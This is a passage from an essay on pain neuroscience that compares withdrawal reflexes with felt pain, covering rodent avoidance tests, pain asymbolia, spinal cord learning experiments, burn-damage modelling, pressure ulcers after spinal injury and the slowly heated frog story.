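The cingulate lesions favour the first explanation. Johansen's rats had an intact brainstem and kept licking, but they didn't learn to avoid the place where their paw had hurt. If licking tracked how unpleasant the injury was, it should have declined along with the avoidance. Someone who thinks the brainstem can feel pain could reply that the injury was still unpleasant and the lesion affected only learning, though the prodding test makes that harder to believe.

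Silencing the amygdala reduced attention to the paw in Corder's mice, which seems odd if the brainstem can organise licking without it. The brainstem may contain the circuit for licking while the forebrain adjusts how readily licking occurs. Decerebration would then remove forebrain signals that suppress licking as well as those that promote it, whereas silencing a few amygdala neurons might remove only signals that promote it. The stimuli also differed, and a pinprick or a drop of hot water, unlike formalin, may be too brief to produce licking unless the forebrain contributes. The loss of licking in Huang and colleagues' mice is easier to explain, because the researchers killed neurons that project to the brainstem as well as the thalamus.

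Turning towards the injury is even weaker evidence of unpleasantness, because a rat's head moved early both after a pinprick and when Blivis and colleagues touched its paw with a blunt wooden stick.

Licking on its own is therefore a poor measure of unpleasantness. Avoiding a place is a better one, because the animal gives something up or acts on a past injury when no stimulus is left to trigger a reflex. But avoidance still only shows that harm has changed the animal's choices, and a system could in principle learn from harm without feeling anything.

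### Why two pain tests can give opposite results for one drug

A withdrawal test measures how much heat or pressure makes an animal withdraw its paw, or how long the animal takes to withdraw it. The test is quick and needs no training, so researchers have used it for decades to screen painkillers. But a drug can change the movement without relieving pain, or relieve pain without changing the movement. The table gives the expected results when a rat receives each kind of drug during conditioning and chooses a compartment after the drug has worn off.

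| What the drug does | Withdrawal test | Place avoidance test |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens muscles | Slower withdrawal, a false sign of pain relief | Normal avoidance |
| Blocks nociceptive signals in the spinal cord | Slower withdrawal | Less avoidance |
| Makes pain less unpleasant | Normal withdrawal, so the drug seems useless | Less avoidance |
| Stops the rat from forming memories | Normal withdrawal | Less avoidance, a false sign of pain relief |
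| Is pleasant in itself | Normal withdrawal | Possibly less avoidance, because the pleasure offsets the pain |

*“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* reports that timolol and clonidine both stopped rodents from avoiding a chamber where they had received painful injections, at doses that didn't reduce their immediate responses to the injections. Clonidine is a known painkiller, so it may well have made the pain less unpleasant. It is less clear that timolol did, because it blocks some of the receptors for adrenaline and noradrenaline, which help strengthen memories of emotional events. The animals may have felt just as much pain but remembered it less well.

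Morphine's effect on withdrawal reflexes depends on the dose and where it acts. Large doses slow a rat's withdrawal from heat, partly by acting in the spinal cord. But Corder's group found that morphine could reduce other pain behaviours without changing reflexes.

The tests can also conflict because they measure responses to different stimuli. A common withdrawal test presses a thin, calibrated filament against the sole. According to IASP, Qiufu Ma, who worked with Huang, said his laboratory had found a set of spinal neurons needed for the pain that brushing the skin causes after nerve injury. This pain matters more to patients than pain from a poke, but the filament test didn't detect its loss.

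Patients with nerve damage often complain most about pain that occurs when nothing is touching them, which a withdrawal test can't measure. Researchers can test for it by giving an injured animal a painkiller in one compartment and seeing whether it later prefers that compartment. If uninjured animals show no such preference, the injured ones were probably seeking relief rather than the drug's other effects.

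Rats that have reared up often don't withdraw a pricked hind paw, so a drug that made them rear more would look like a painkiller in a test that didn't account for posture.

### Does the reflex start at the same strength as pain?

In people, researchers can gradually increase an electric shock, record from a leg muscle and ask when the shock begins to hurt. In 1977 the French neurophysiologist Jean-Claude Willer found that the reflex and pain began at almost the same current. Many researchers have since used the reflex as an objective stand-in for pain.

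Later studies disagree on whether pain or the reflex takes less current to produce. Thorell and colleagues found that pain took less. Henrich and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they set each shock to 1.5 times the reflex threshold and asked 15 volunteers to rate it from 0 to 10, with 5 as the point where it became painful. Single shocks averaged 3.7, so the typical shock was strong enough to trigger a withdrawal reflex but not to hurt. Two shocks at once averaged 5.0, the point where shocks became painful.

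The difference may come mostly from methods. The reflex threshold depends on how much muscle activity researchers require to count a reflex, and the pain threshold depends on how people use the scale. Electric shocks also excite touch fibres, not only nociceptors, and touch may help trigger the reflex without adding to the pain. I wouldn't read much into the order of the two thresholds in any one study. They are close on average, but that doesn't show that one response causes the other, because both grow as the shock gets stronger.

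A better test is to change the pain or the reflex without changing the stimulus. In 2011 Ruth Ruscheweyh and colleagues gave 27 volunteers painful shocks while directing their attention in different ways. Listening to favourite music or imagining a pleasant scene reduced the pain but not the reflex. Concentrating on where a brush was touching the skin reduced both, and concentrating on the pain increased both. So the brain can sometimes reduce pain by weakening the spinal cord's response, and sometimes at a later stage that doesn't affect the reflex.

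Changing the stimulus can also separate the reflex from pain. Moving Henrich's paired shocks farther apart shrank the reflex, while pain tended to rise. Gentle heat gave Franz's volunteers mild pain but no early reflex. A researcher using the reflex to measure pain would have got the direction of change wrong in the first case and missed the pain in the second.

### Pain that doesn't bother the person

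In pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, people recognise pain but aren't bothered by it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the condition in 1928. When they pricked one patient's palm, she winced a little, said it hurt, laughed, and held her hand out further towards them. She never pulled her arm away with any force or tried to avoid the examiner.

Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported six more cases in 1988. All six had damage to the insula on one side of the brain, and none had lost basic sensation. They could tell that a stimulus was painful, but they didn't withdraw from it normally and showed little or no distress, wherever on the body the doctors applied it. They also didn't react normally to threatening gestures.

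This seems to conflict with the rodent experiments, in which withdrawal survived. If the spinal cord organises withdrawal, losing the unpleasantness shouldn't abolish it. Doctors at the bedside may have been looking for the large movement people make when something hurts, such as snatching back an arm and turning away, much of which depends on the brain. The slight wince in Schilder and Stengel's patient could be what was left of the reflex, and a small burst of muscle activity would be easy to miss by eye. Or the brain damage may have strengthened descending inhibition. Recording from the muscles would help distinguish these explanations.

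The philosopher Nikola Grahek took asymbolia as proof that pain can lack unpleasantness, and that people who feel such pain are no longer motivated to protect themselves. Colin Klein (not the Klein who wrote about the decapitated frogs) disagrees. He argues that people with asymbolia have stopped caring about their bodies, so they could feel ordinary pain and still not be moved by it. Their indifference to threatening gestures supports his view, because a raised fist hasn't yet caused any pain. But it doesn't refute Grahek, because damage to the insula could have disrupted both the unpleasantness of pain and the response to threats. On either view, people can recognize and report pain without being motivated to protect themselves.

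*Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* discusses H.M., whose surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes, including the amygdala, to treat epilepsy. In one experiment, he didn't call even the strongest heat painful, though others did. People with asymbolia, by contrast, do recognise pain. H.M. didn't have the injuries that are common in people born unable to feel pain, but he was 27 when he had the operation, so he had already had years to learn what to avoid, and he needed care for the rest of his life because he couldn't form new memories. His case shows that a person can stay reasonably safe with reduced pain under those conditions, but not how much the reflexes contributed.

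The results of older operations on the frontal lobes look more like those of the rodent experiments. Ronald Melzack and Kenneth Casey noted in 1968 that patients often said afterwards that their chronic pain was still there but no longer bothered them. The same patients could complain loudly about a pinprick or a mild burn. Evidently, a lasting pain can stop being unpleasant while a new injury still hurts in the usual way.

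### Pain without movement

Anaesthetists often give drugs such as rocuronium, which stop muscles from contracting by blocking signals from motor neurons to muscle. These drugs don't dull pain. In 1947 the American anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him with a large dose of curare. He stayed fully conscious, and the drug gave him no pain relief.

A patient who receives a paralysing drug with too little anaesthetic can feel the surgery but be unable to pull away, speak or grimace. A national audit in the United Kingdom and Ireland, published in 2014, estimated that patients reported awareness during about 1 in 8,000 general anaesthetics with a paralysing drug, compared with 1 in 136,000 without one. Not all of these patients felt pain, and many were distressed mainly by the paralysis.

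This separates pain from movement but not necessarily from the reflex. The drug acts after the signal has left the spinal cord, so the motor neurons may still be firing as they would for a withdrawal. Chen and colleagues' patient without A-beta fibres is better evidence that pain can occur without the reflex, since his muscles worked and he still had no reflex when the pain was severe.

Doctors can check for awareness by inflating a cuff around one arm before they inject the paralysing drug, so that the drug doesn't reach the forearm and hand. They then ask the patient to squeeze with that hand. In a 2017 study of 260 patients by Robert Sanders and colleagues, 12 squeezed on request shortly after a doctor put a breathing tube down their throat, and 5 of those squeezed again to signal that they were in pain. Most patients who respond this way remember nothing afterwards, so asking patients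 when they wake up misses them.

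## What can the spinal cord learn on its own?

A spinal cord that has lost its connection to the brain can still learn to hold a leg where it won't get a shock. Experience also shapes the withdrawal reflex itself early in life. Learning therefore isn't confined to the brain, even though mice with silenced amygdala neurons avoided harmful places less while still pulling their paws away from harm.

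### How much of the reflex is inborn?

Newborn rats often move the wrong way in response to noxious stimuli. Waldenström Ellervik, Thelin and colleagues (2003), in *Developmental learning in a pain-related system*, tested how young rats move their tails in response to heat. Ten days after birth, 64% of the movements went towards the heat, which is worse than chance. By day 21, fewer than 10% did.

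Genes seem to provide only rough wiring. According to *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024), chemical signals guide sensory fibres to suitable interneurons, but the early connections are diffuse and could drive many muscles. Petersson (2003) argues in *Spontaneous Movements during Sleep Guide Spinal Self-organization* that genes could hardly do more, because fitting the circuit to the exact shape of each animal's body would require an enormous amount of genetic information.

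Touch can train a reflex that protects against burns. Newborn rats rarely encounter anything noxious, so they have little chance to learn from the worse burn they would get by swinging the tail into heat. Waldenström Ellervik and colleagues found that anaesthetising the tail stopped the reflex from improving at all, while blocking noxious input but sparing touch still let it improve considerably.

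Much of this touch comes from the rats' own twitches during sleep. In Petersson's account, each twitch adjusts the receptive field of one muscle:

1. An interneuron that drives the muscle fires spontaneously, and the muscle twitches.
2. The twitch lifts one patch of the sole off the ground and presses another patch down.
3. The lifted patch sends fewer touch signals to the cord, and the pressed patch sends more.
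4. The interneuron's connection from the lifted patch grows stronger relative to its connection from the pressed patch.

After thousands of twitches, the muscle responds most to noxious stimuli on the skin that it pulls away. Petersson simulated the process with a standard learning rule:

Δ*w* = *ηy*(*x* − *yw*)

Here *w* is the strength of the connection from one patch of skin, *y* is the interneuron's activity, *x* is the signal arriving from that patch, and *η* sets the speed of learning. Touch inhibits the relay cells in this model, so *x* is largest for skin that the twitch has lifted off the ground. Subtracting *yw* stops the connections from growing without limit. After 10,000 rounds of a simulation covering 597 points on the sole, the receptive fields matched the muscles' movements with correlations of 0.85 to 0.94, about the same as in adult rats. When the model learned from any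 strong input, instead of only after a twitch, the correlations stayed below 0.4.

The model works only if sleeping rats twitch in a suitable way. Petersson filmed them and found that the sole was on or near the ground about 92% of the time and that a single muscle dominated about a fifth of the hind leg's movements.

To test whether real rats learn from twitches, the Lund team gave them false feedback. A fast camera detected twitches of the tail and triggered a puff of air about 40 milliseconds after each one began. Some rats felt the puff on the side the tail was moving towards, as if the tail had bumped into something. Others felt it on the side the tail was leaving. In the second group, the reflex error rate rose by 9.2% per two-hour session. Neither puffs on the natural side nor puffs unrelated to the twitches had a significant effect. The researchers could make the reflex worse but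 not measurably speed up its improvement, perhaps because the rats already had plenty of normal feedback.

*Spontaneous muscle twitches during sleep guide spinal self-organization* (Petersson, Waldenström Ellervik and colleagues, 2003) compares these twitches to the movements of human fetuses. Human reflexes become more precise at around this stage. *Changing Balance of Spinal Cord Excitability and Nociceptive Brain Activity* reports that infants' withdrawal reflexes were about 0.3 seconds shorter for each extra week of gestational age. This fits a similar process in humans, but it doesn't show that twitches cause the change.

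The reflex can adapt to an unusual body if the change comes early enough. Thelin and Schouenborg cite experiments in which surgeons moved a tendon or rerouted nerves in newborn rats, and the reflexes adjusted to the new arrangement. Waldenström Ellervik and colleagues found that depriving the tail of sensation no longer changed the reflex in adult rats.

### What stops the tuning?

The tuning seems to depend on NMDA receptors, proteins that help strengthen connections between neurons. They respond to a chemical signal from one neuron only if the receiving neuron is already strongly excited, so they can detect when two neurons are active together. The brain uses them in many kinds of learning. Grau and colleagues report that blocking them with a drug prevents the reflex from becoming accurate. The two mouse strains with distorted receptive fields also suggest that these receptors are involved,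 because both strains have trouble strengthening connections in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. But the comparison included only four strains, so this could be a coincidence.

Cutting the spinal cord also prevents the tuning. Levinsson, Luo and colleagues (*Developmental tuning in a spinal nociceptive system*, 1999) cut the cords of newborn rats and tested the animals as adults. Their receptive fields still resembled those of newborns, and the rats often moved towards the stimulus.

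The brain probably doesn't specify which of the cord's connections are correct. Petersson points out that the fibres running down from the brain are still very immature at this age, and suggests that the brain merely makes the learning possible. It could do so by causing the twitches, since Sokoloff (2020) reports that the brainstem produces most of them in infant rats. A cord disconnected from the brainstem would then have few twitches to learn from.

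However, missing twitches can't be the whole explanation, because Grau and colleagues report that cutting the cord can also undo tuning that has already taken place. This must take a while, since Thelin and Schouenborg found well-organised receptive fields in mice within two hours of cutting their cords. An accurate reflex therefore works without the brain, but the cord apparently needs the brain to develop and maintain that accuracy.

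### Sore paws and warning signals

Reflex tuning happens in young animals whose spinal cord is still connected to the brain. To test what the cord can learn on its own, researchers cut it in adult animals and stimulate the legs or tail.

The simplest changes need only one kind of stimulus. A spinal reflex can weaken when a harmless stimulus repeats, and strengthen after an injury. After researchers inject capsaicin into a spinal rat's paw, the paw withdraws from filaments too soft to excite nociceptors. This sensitivity could help protect an injured area from further damage, but the cord hasn't learned how one event relates to another.

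In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal comes to respond differently to one stimulus because another has regularly followed it. The neurobiologist Richard Thompson and his students tested whether this could happen in animals whose spinal cords had been cut. They gave a weak shock to one nerve in the leg, which made the leg flex slightly, and then a strong shock to another nerve. After repeated pairings, the weak shock produced a stronger flexion than it did in animals that had received the two shocks separately. Later experiments showed that the weak shock had to come first and that blocking NMDA receptors disrupted the learning. The learned response gradually disappeared when the weak shock was repeated alone.

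Spinal conditioning doesn't always strengthen withdrawal, even though withdrawing earlier could spare a leg some damage. Grau's laboratory paired a weak shock to a spinal rat's hind leg with a strong shock to its tail 30 times. Afterwards, the leg shock made the tail slower to flick away from heat. The rats learned less if they had already received the leg shock many times by itself, or if it came with a more noticeable stimulus. Psychologists had traditionally explained both effects by attention, but these rats' brains received no signals from the leg or tail.

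Spinal cats can also adjust their steps. If an obstacle repeatedly hits the top of the paw at the same point in the leg's forward swing, the cat lifts that leg higher over successive steps. It keeps doing this for several steps after the obstacle is gone.

### Learning to keep a leg up

In instrumental learning, the relation between a response and its outcome causes a lasting change in behaviour. Ferguson, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training*, give a detailed procedure for testing this in the spinal cord:

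1. Cut a rat's cord high in the chest region, at the second thoracic vertebra, and let the rat recover.
2. Place it in a tube with its hind legs hanging freely, and attach a thin metal rod to one paw.
3. Put salt water underneath, so that the rod touches it when the leg extends and completes a circuit.
4. Shock the tibialis anterior muscle for as long as the rod is in the water. The shock makes the leg flex, which lifts the rod out.
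5. Continue for 30 minutes.

The researchers call this rat the master. A second rat, the yoked rat, gets shocks at the same times and for as long as the master does, regardless of where its own leg is. A third gets no shocks. Before training, the researchers adjust the current for each rat so that a brief shock flexes the leg with a force of 0.4 newtons, because a rat with a weak initial response may fail to learn.

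For each minute, the researchers calculate how long the leg stays up on average:

flexion duration = (60 − seconds in the water) / (number of flexions + 1)

If a leg spends 12 seconds in the water and flexes 11 times, the score is 48/12, or 4 seconds. If it spends 3 seconds in the water and flexes twice, the score is 57/3, or 19 seconds.

Master rats hold the leg up for longer and longer, while yoked rats don't. To test whether the training has a lasting effect, the researchers later put all three rats in the master's position, where each can avoid shocks by keeping its own leg up.

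| Rat | Shocks during training | Flexion during training | Later test with avoidable shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | When its own leg extends | Gets longer | Learns faster than the unshocked rat |
| Yoked | When the master's leg extends | Doesn't get longer | Fails to learn |
| Unshocked | None | Not applicable | Learns |

Grau's team found that the leg stays up because of learning driven by the start of the shock, not by the relief when flexing ends it. In a master rat, the shock always starts with the leg in about the same position, and sensors in the muscles signal that position to the cord. Grau and colleagues compare this to tapping a finger on a table, where the downward movement and the contact arrive together. On this account, the cord can detect the relation between leg position and shock directly, without storing them as two separate events and connecting them afterwards.

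The shock must also be neither too weak nor too strong. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, report that rats soon stopped responding to weak shocks, while very strong ones made the leg jerk up each time but produced no learning.

To check that the cut was complete, Ferguson and colleagues made sure, among other things, that the rats didn't cry out when shocked. Unless the isolated cord itself can feel, these rats learn from a noxious stimulus without felt pain.

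### Shocks the rat can't control

Once they could control the shocks, yoked rats didn't learn as well as unshocked ones, contrary to what Grau's team had expected. Six minutes of intermittent, uncontrollable shock prevented learning 24 hours later. Shocks to the tail or the opposite leg also prevented it, so the cause wasn't simply a tired muscle.

This resembles learned helplessness, in which intact animals that have had inescapable shocks later fail to escape shocks they could avoid. Psychologists have often suggested that these animals come to expect that nothing they do will help. Grau and colleagues explain the spinal version without appealing to expectation. They propose that uncontrollable shock overexcites the nociceptive circuits, leaving their connections little capacity for learning. This would also explain why injecting NMDA a day before the test prevents spinal learning, even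 though blocking NMDA receptors, which the chemical activates, prevents it too.

An injury can have the same effect. Capsaicin and formalin both impair spinal learning, and Ferguson and colleagues still saw the impairment a day after injecting formalin. The cord may therefore learn worst when the body is already injured and a new protective habit would be especially useful.

However, shock and capsaicin do not impair later learning if the hind legs are flexed at the time, which is the protective position, but they do if the legs are extended. Rats that first learn to control a shock are also resistant to the effects of uncontrollable shock later.

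### Neurons for learning and neurons for remembering

In *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation* (2024), Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for spinal learning. They used pairs of mice with dangling hind legs. One mouse got a shock when its leg drooped too far, and the other got the same shock regardless of what its own leg was doing. According to RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, only the first mouse learned to keep its leg up, which took 10 minutes.

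The next day, the researchers swapped the roles. The trained mouse now received shocks regardless of its leg position, but it still held its leg up, so the cord had kept some memory of the first session.

The team then repeated the tests in six kinds of genetically modified mice, each with a different group of spinal neurons disabled. Two groups of inhibitory neurons turned out to matter:

- Neurons in the dorsal horn that use the gene *Ptf1a* were necessary for learning. Without them, the mice didn't adapt to the shocks. Silencing them during the role swap the next day made no difference.
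- Neurons towards the front of the cord that use the gene *En1* were necessary for recall. When the team silenced them the day after training, the mice behaved as if they had never learned anything.

Lavaud and colleagues think the dorsal neurons filter sensory signals so that the cues linked to leg position stand out. They identify the neurons needed for recall as Renshaw cells, which receive signals from motor neurons and inhibit them in return.

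When normal mice repeated the original task on the second day, they raised their legs into the safe position faster than on the first. Exciting the *En1* neurons made this recall 80% faster. Changing the activity of Renshaw cells altered how the mice expressed the adaptation but not the adaptation itself, so these cells may control access to the memory without storing it.

The experiment shows only that a shock changed where the mouse held its leg, although RIKEN's announcement describes the cord as linking leg position with "an unpleasant feeling".

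### Does this count as learning?

In 1962 the zoologist Adrian Horridge trained headless cockroaches in much the same way, shocking a leg whenever it hung too low. Physiologists later adapted his method for spinal rats and reported that master and yoked animals behaved differently. The psychologists Church and Lerner objected that this difference could arise without learning.

The yoked leg can spend longer in the water than the master's leg even if neither has learned anything. This could happen if both legs simply jerk up when shocked and then sink at an irregular pace. The first time, the master's leg reaches the water after 3 seconds, and the shock lifts both legs before the yoked leg, which would have taken 5 seconds, gets there. The next time, the yoked leg reaches the water after 3 seconds and stays in it for 2 more, until the master's leg touches down and sets off the next shock.

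This is a good objection to any experiment that only compares time in the water. Grau's team therefore measured flexion duration. Mechanical legs wouldn't stay flexed longer each time as the session went on, and the master's leg might even score lower because it flexes more often. Real master rats' scores rose, except when the shocks were very strong, when the rats behaved like Church and Lerner's machine. The later test is even better evidence because all the rats then face the same task, so any difference between the groups must come from their earlier training.

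Some critics accept these results but say the cord has only adjusted a response it already had. The shock made the leg flex from the start, and training made the flexion last longer. They argue that true learning links things that had no connection before, and that this requires a brain.

Grau and colleagues reply that few laboratory tasks would pass this test. When an animal learns to blink at a tone that precedes a puff of air, for example, researchers who look closely usually find that the tone already had a slight tendency to cause blinking. Even a rat that learns to press a bar for food builds on existing behaviour. Their defence of the word "learning" is convincing, and the spinal results clearly meet the definition of instrumental learning given above. But they also accept that learning in the cord is "highly prepared", meaning that its existing wiring tightly restricts what it can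 learn. For protection, this restriction matters more than whether the change is called learning, because none of these experiments shows an isolated cord acquiring a protective movement that it couldn't already make.

Grau's own laboratory found a stranger problem. After 30 minutes of training, the leg stayed flexed even when the researchers numbed the cord with lidocaine, cut the nerve to the muscle, or removed the part of the cord that the learning depends on. Numbing the cord or cutting the nerve before training prevented learning, so the cord was needed to acquire the response but not to maintain it.

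The change seems to be partly in the connection between nerve and muscle. Training increased the labelling of acetylcholine receptors there. Motor neurons use acetylcholine to make muscles contract, and curare, which blocks those receptors, quickly made the leg drop. Stimulating the nerve and muscle together also lengthened flexion, without any input from the cord.

A leg that stays up just after training is therefore poor evidence of a memory in the cord. But a stronger connection in one muscle can't explain why training one leg also makes later learning easier in the other, as Ferguson and colleagues report. Nor can it explain why silencing neurons in the cord a day later removed the signs of training in Lavaud's mice. Training probably leaves traces in both the cord and the muscle, and the trace in the muscle may account for much of the response in the first minutes.

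### What isolated cords haven't been shown to do

The master rat learns to avoid a leg position rather than a place. If the water level rose, the learned posture might no longer keep the rod dry, and the cord would presumably need more shocks to adjust. Grau and colleagues classify avoiding a place where an animal was hurt as dependent on the brain, and none of these experiments shows an isolated cord doing it.

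The spinal cord below a cut receives signals only from the part of the body it serves, so it cannot respond to danger that is only seen, heard or smelled. It can learn from a weak touch that comes just before a strong shock, but something has to touch the skin or stimulate a nerve first.

Delays between events probably also limit what the cord can learn. Grau and colleagues credit the hippocampus with learning about events separated in time, mapping space, and remembering what happened where and when. The leg experiment involves no such delay, because the shock begins as soon as the leg reaches the wrong position.

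In an intact animal, the brain can pass some of its learning on to the cord. The American neuroscientist Jonathan Wolpaw rewarded monkeys with fruit juice for making a spinal reflex stronger or weaker. After long training, he cut the cord above the reflex circuit, and the change remained. Lotze's old suggestion that the brain trains the cord was therefore right about some reflexes.

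## Which injuries do withdrawal reflexes fail to prevent?

A withdrawal reflex works best when something suddenly harms one patch of skin and moving that patch away ends the contact. But in many serious injuries, the damage builds up over hours, the danger surrounds the whole body, or the harm never excites a nociceptor.

### Burns that take hours

Skin can burn in a second or over several hours, depending on the temperature. In *Studies of Thermal Injury*, Moritz and Henriques (1947) heated the skin of pigs and people and found that at 44°C it took six hours to kill the epidermis, the outer layer. According to Springborg, Wessel and colleagues (2021), in *Methodology and applicability of the human contact burn injury model*, each extra degree up to 51°C halved the time. Below 44°C, repair kept up with the damage.

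Henriques turned the measurements into a formula for total damage, Ω. He assumed that heat destroys something in the skin, probably protein, and that the rate depends on temperature as it does in an ordinary chemical reaction:

Ω = *P* ∫ exp(−*E*/*RT*) d*t*

Here *T* is the temperature of the skin in kelvins, *t* is time in seconds and *R* is the gas constant. The integral adds up the damage from every moment of the exposure. *A Heat Transfer Analysis of Scald Injury* (Palla, 1981) gives Henriques's other constants as *E* = 150,000 calories per mole and *P* = 3.1 × 10⁹⁸ per second. Ahmed, Noojin and Denton (2022) explain in *Damage integral and other predictive formulas for nonisothermal heating during laser exposure* that Henriques took a total of 0.53 to mean reversible injury and a total of 1 to mean the death of the deepest layer of the epidermis.

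If the temperature stays constant, the time needed to reach Ω = 1 is

*t* = exp(*E*/*RT*) / *P*

At 44°C, or 317.15 kelvins, *E*/*RT* is 236.48 if *R* is rounded to 2, as in Palla's report. Dividing the exponential of that number by *P* gives about 16,300 seconds, or 4.5 hours, which is fairly close to the measured six hours. With the more exact value of 1.987 for *R*, the same constants give 21 hours, because the exponent is so large that even a small change in *R* greatly changes the result.

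The table compares this shortcut with measured times. The figure for 49°C comes from *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital*, which summarises Moritz and Henriques's results. The three figures for hotter water come from Palla.

| Temperature | Measured time to burn | Time from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 44°C | 6 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 49°C | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
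| 56°C | 15 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 60°C | 5 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 70°C | 1 second | 0.0003 seconds |

The shortcut works for long exposures but fails badly for short ones, because skin takes time to reach the temperature of the water. Ahmed and colleagues note that the deepest layer of the epidermis took about 20 seconds to reach the temperature of the surface. Palla therefore calculated how the skin's temperature changes during and after a scald, and also adjusted *E* for high temperatures. The results agreed well with the measurements. Henriques's constants are still in use, and *A Dosimetric Reappraisal of the Photobiomodulation Literature* (2026) calls them the canonical reference for modelling skin damage.

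One second in water at 70°C therefore does about as much harm as six hours at 44°C. Similarly, in a more recent study on pigs, *Development of a Consistent and Reproducible Porcine Scald Burn Model*, five seconds at 80 or 90°C and ten minutes at 50°C all produced scalds of moderate severity.

Withdrawal reflexes are well suited to short exposures. Water at 60°C takes about five seconds to burn an adult. Franz and colleagues recorded early reflexes to heat in people with spinal cord injuries, and these began after about 0.19 seconds. Even a person who waited for the slow, burning second pain would usually have time to move.

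Heat nociceptors in the skin respond at 44°C. *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior* (Morrison, Perini and Dunham, 2013) puts their threshold at around 38 to 42°C, a few degrees below the point where tissue proteins start to break down. But 44°C takes six hours to kill the epidermis, so staying put for ten minutes is harmless. Because the temperature is the same throughout, a reflex that responded only to the present temperature would have to withdraw both early and late, or not at all. Withdrawing every time would prevent the burn, but the animal would also give up a lot of harmless warmth.

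Five minutes at 45°C leaves the skin more sensitive to pain for a while, according to Springborg and colleagues, and this might make a real reflex trigger sooner the next time. But the increased sensitivity isn't a running total of the damage. In the standard burn that pain researchers give to volunteers, a plate at 47°C rests on the calf for seven minutes. Some studies reported blisters in a fifth of the volunteers. Presumably they kept their legs still, so either the heat didn't trigger a strong reflex or the brain suppressed it.

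A burn can also happen too fast for a withdrawal reflex to prevent it. Palla's model predicts that skin survives boiling water for less than about 0.2 seconds, so a muscle that starts to contract after 0.19 seconds has no time to move the limb. The damage also continues after contact ends, because the skin stays hot. After one second in water at 70°C, about a quarter of the injury happens while the skin is cooling.

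### Sitting still too long

Pressure can also do harm slowly. When someone sits without moving, the seat squeezes the tissue over the bones of the pelvis and reduces its blood supply. If this goes on long enough, the tissue dies and an ulcer opens. Most people avoid this by shifting their weight without thinking whenever they become uncomfortable.

A person with a complete spinal cord injury may still have vigorous withdrawal reflexes in the legs but doesn't get the urge to shift their weight while sitting. The reflex is a poor substitute for that urge because it bends a leg away from a stimulus but doesn't lift the pelvis off a chair.

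Sprigle, Allen and Olds (2026), in *Identifying Pressure Ulcer Risk Factors in Persons With Spinal Cord Injury*, analysed answers from 13,990 Americans with spinal cord injuries, many of whom answered in more than one year. Participants said whether they had had a pressure sore with open or broken skin in the past 12 months, and 29% of the answers were yes. The rate was 26% one year after the injury and 34% after 30 years or more, so decades of experience evidently don't prevent these sores. People who had already had a sore had about 1.5 times the odds of another.

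*Clinical Remote Monitoring of Individuals With Spinal Cord Injury* cites recurrence rates as high as 80% for these ulcers and ranks them as the second most common reason people with spinal cord injuries return to hospital.

The figures don't isolate the effect of lost sensation. Paralysis makes it hard to shift weight even for someone who knows they need to, and *Pressure ulcers in individuals with spinal cord injury* lists altered autonomic regulation as another cause. In Sprigle and colleagues' data, the odds of an ulcer were about a third higher for people who used powered wheelchairs than for other participants, perhaps partly because they could move less. However, 27% of the participants had injuries that left them with considerable movement or no lasting deficit, so the rate among people with no sensation could be higher than 29%.

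Missing sensation contributes to injuries and also delays their discovery. The first stage of a pressure ulcer is a red patch on intact skin. A person who could feel it would probably take the weight off, but without sensation they have to find the patch by looking.

The nociceptors around a sore can still send signals to the spinal cord. Grau and colleagues explain that noxious stimulation below a spinal cord injury, without regulation from the brain, can set off uncontrolled bursts of sympathetic activity that make the heart race and the skin sweat. This response does not relieve the pressure on the sore and may itself be dangerous.

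### Slowly heated frogs

In 1869 Goltz put frogs in water and heated it from 17.5°C to 56°C in about ten minutes. The intact frog tried to get out when the water reached 25°C, but a frog without a brain stayed where it was. *Popular Science Monthly* retold the story in its 26th volume, in the mid-1880s.

A brainless frog withdraws its leg if an experimenter slowly heats only its toes, as the English physiologist Michael Foster noted in *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action*, a letter to *Nature* in 1873. This result suggests that a spinal reflex can detect heat that rises gradually.

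Foster argued that heating the whole body dulls the reactions of the nervous system as the water warms. Late in his own experiments, the frogs responded weakly or not at all to both chemicals and heat. Lewes objected that Goltz's frog still reacted to sulphuric acid. Foster replied that a dulled nervous system could still respond to acid, which is a strong and sudden stimulus, but miss the very slight stimulus of slowly warming water. If Foster was right, the frog stayed in the water because the heat was disabling the circuit that should have responded to it.

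Withdrawal would have been of little use anyway, because a frog in a hot bath can only move its leg from one part of the hot water to another. To escape, it has to move its whole body somewhere cooler. The intact frog started to do this at 25°C, probably well before the water was hot enough to injure it.

Reports about intact frogs conflict. In 1872 the German researcher Heinzmann warmed them from about 21°C to 37.5°C over 90 minutes and reported that they didn't try to escape. Carl Fratscher got the same result in 1875 with even slower heating, and his frogs eventually stopped breathing. When he turned up the flame in another experiment, the frog became very agitated and tried to get out. The American biologist William Sedgwick argued in 1888 that the heating rate explained the disagreement. Goltz's water had warmed by almost 4°C a minute, compared with less than 0.2°C a minute for Heinzmann's.

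Modern biologists mostly reject the old story that a frog will stay in slowly heated water until it dies. The zoologist Victor Hutchison said that frogs become more and more active when the water warms by about 1°C a minute, and jump out if they can. In 2018 Agustín Camacho and colleagues heated bullfrogs in a dry container at 0.17 to 0.87°C a minute. All 15 normally hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9°C, and the heating rate made no difference. Of 15 severely dehydrated frogs, 8 stayed and died.

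The slowest of those rates is about the same as Heinzmann's, so heating rate alone doesn't explain why his result differs from the modern one. The bullfrogs were a different species and weren't in water, and the frogs in the older experiments may have had no easy way out. Fratscher's slowest heating rate was outside the range that Camacho's team tested. A healthy frog that can leave a warming place generally does, but the experiments don't rule out that it would stay if the heating were slow enough.

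### Food that makes a rat ill later

Some dangers cause no sensation until it is too late to withdraw. A rat that eats poisoned bait feels nothing wrong while eating. If it survives, it usually refuses that taste afterwards, even if the illness began an hour or more after the meal. Pest controllers call this bait shyness.

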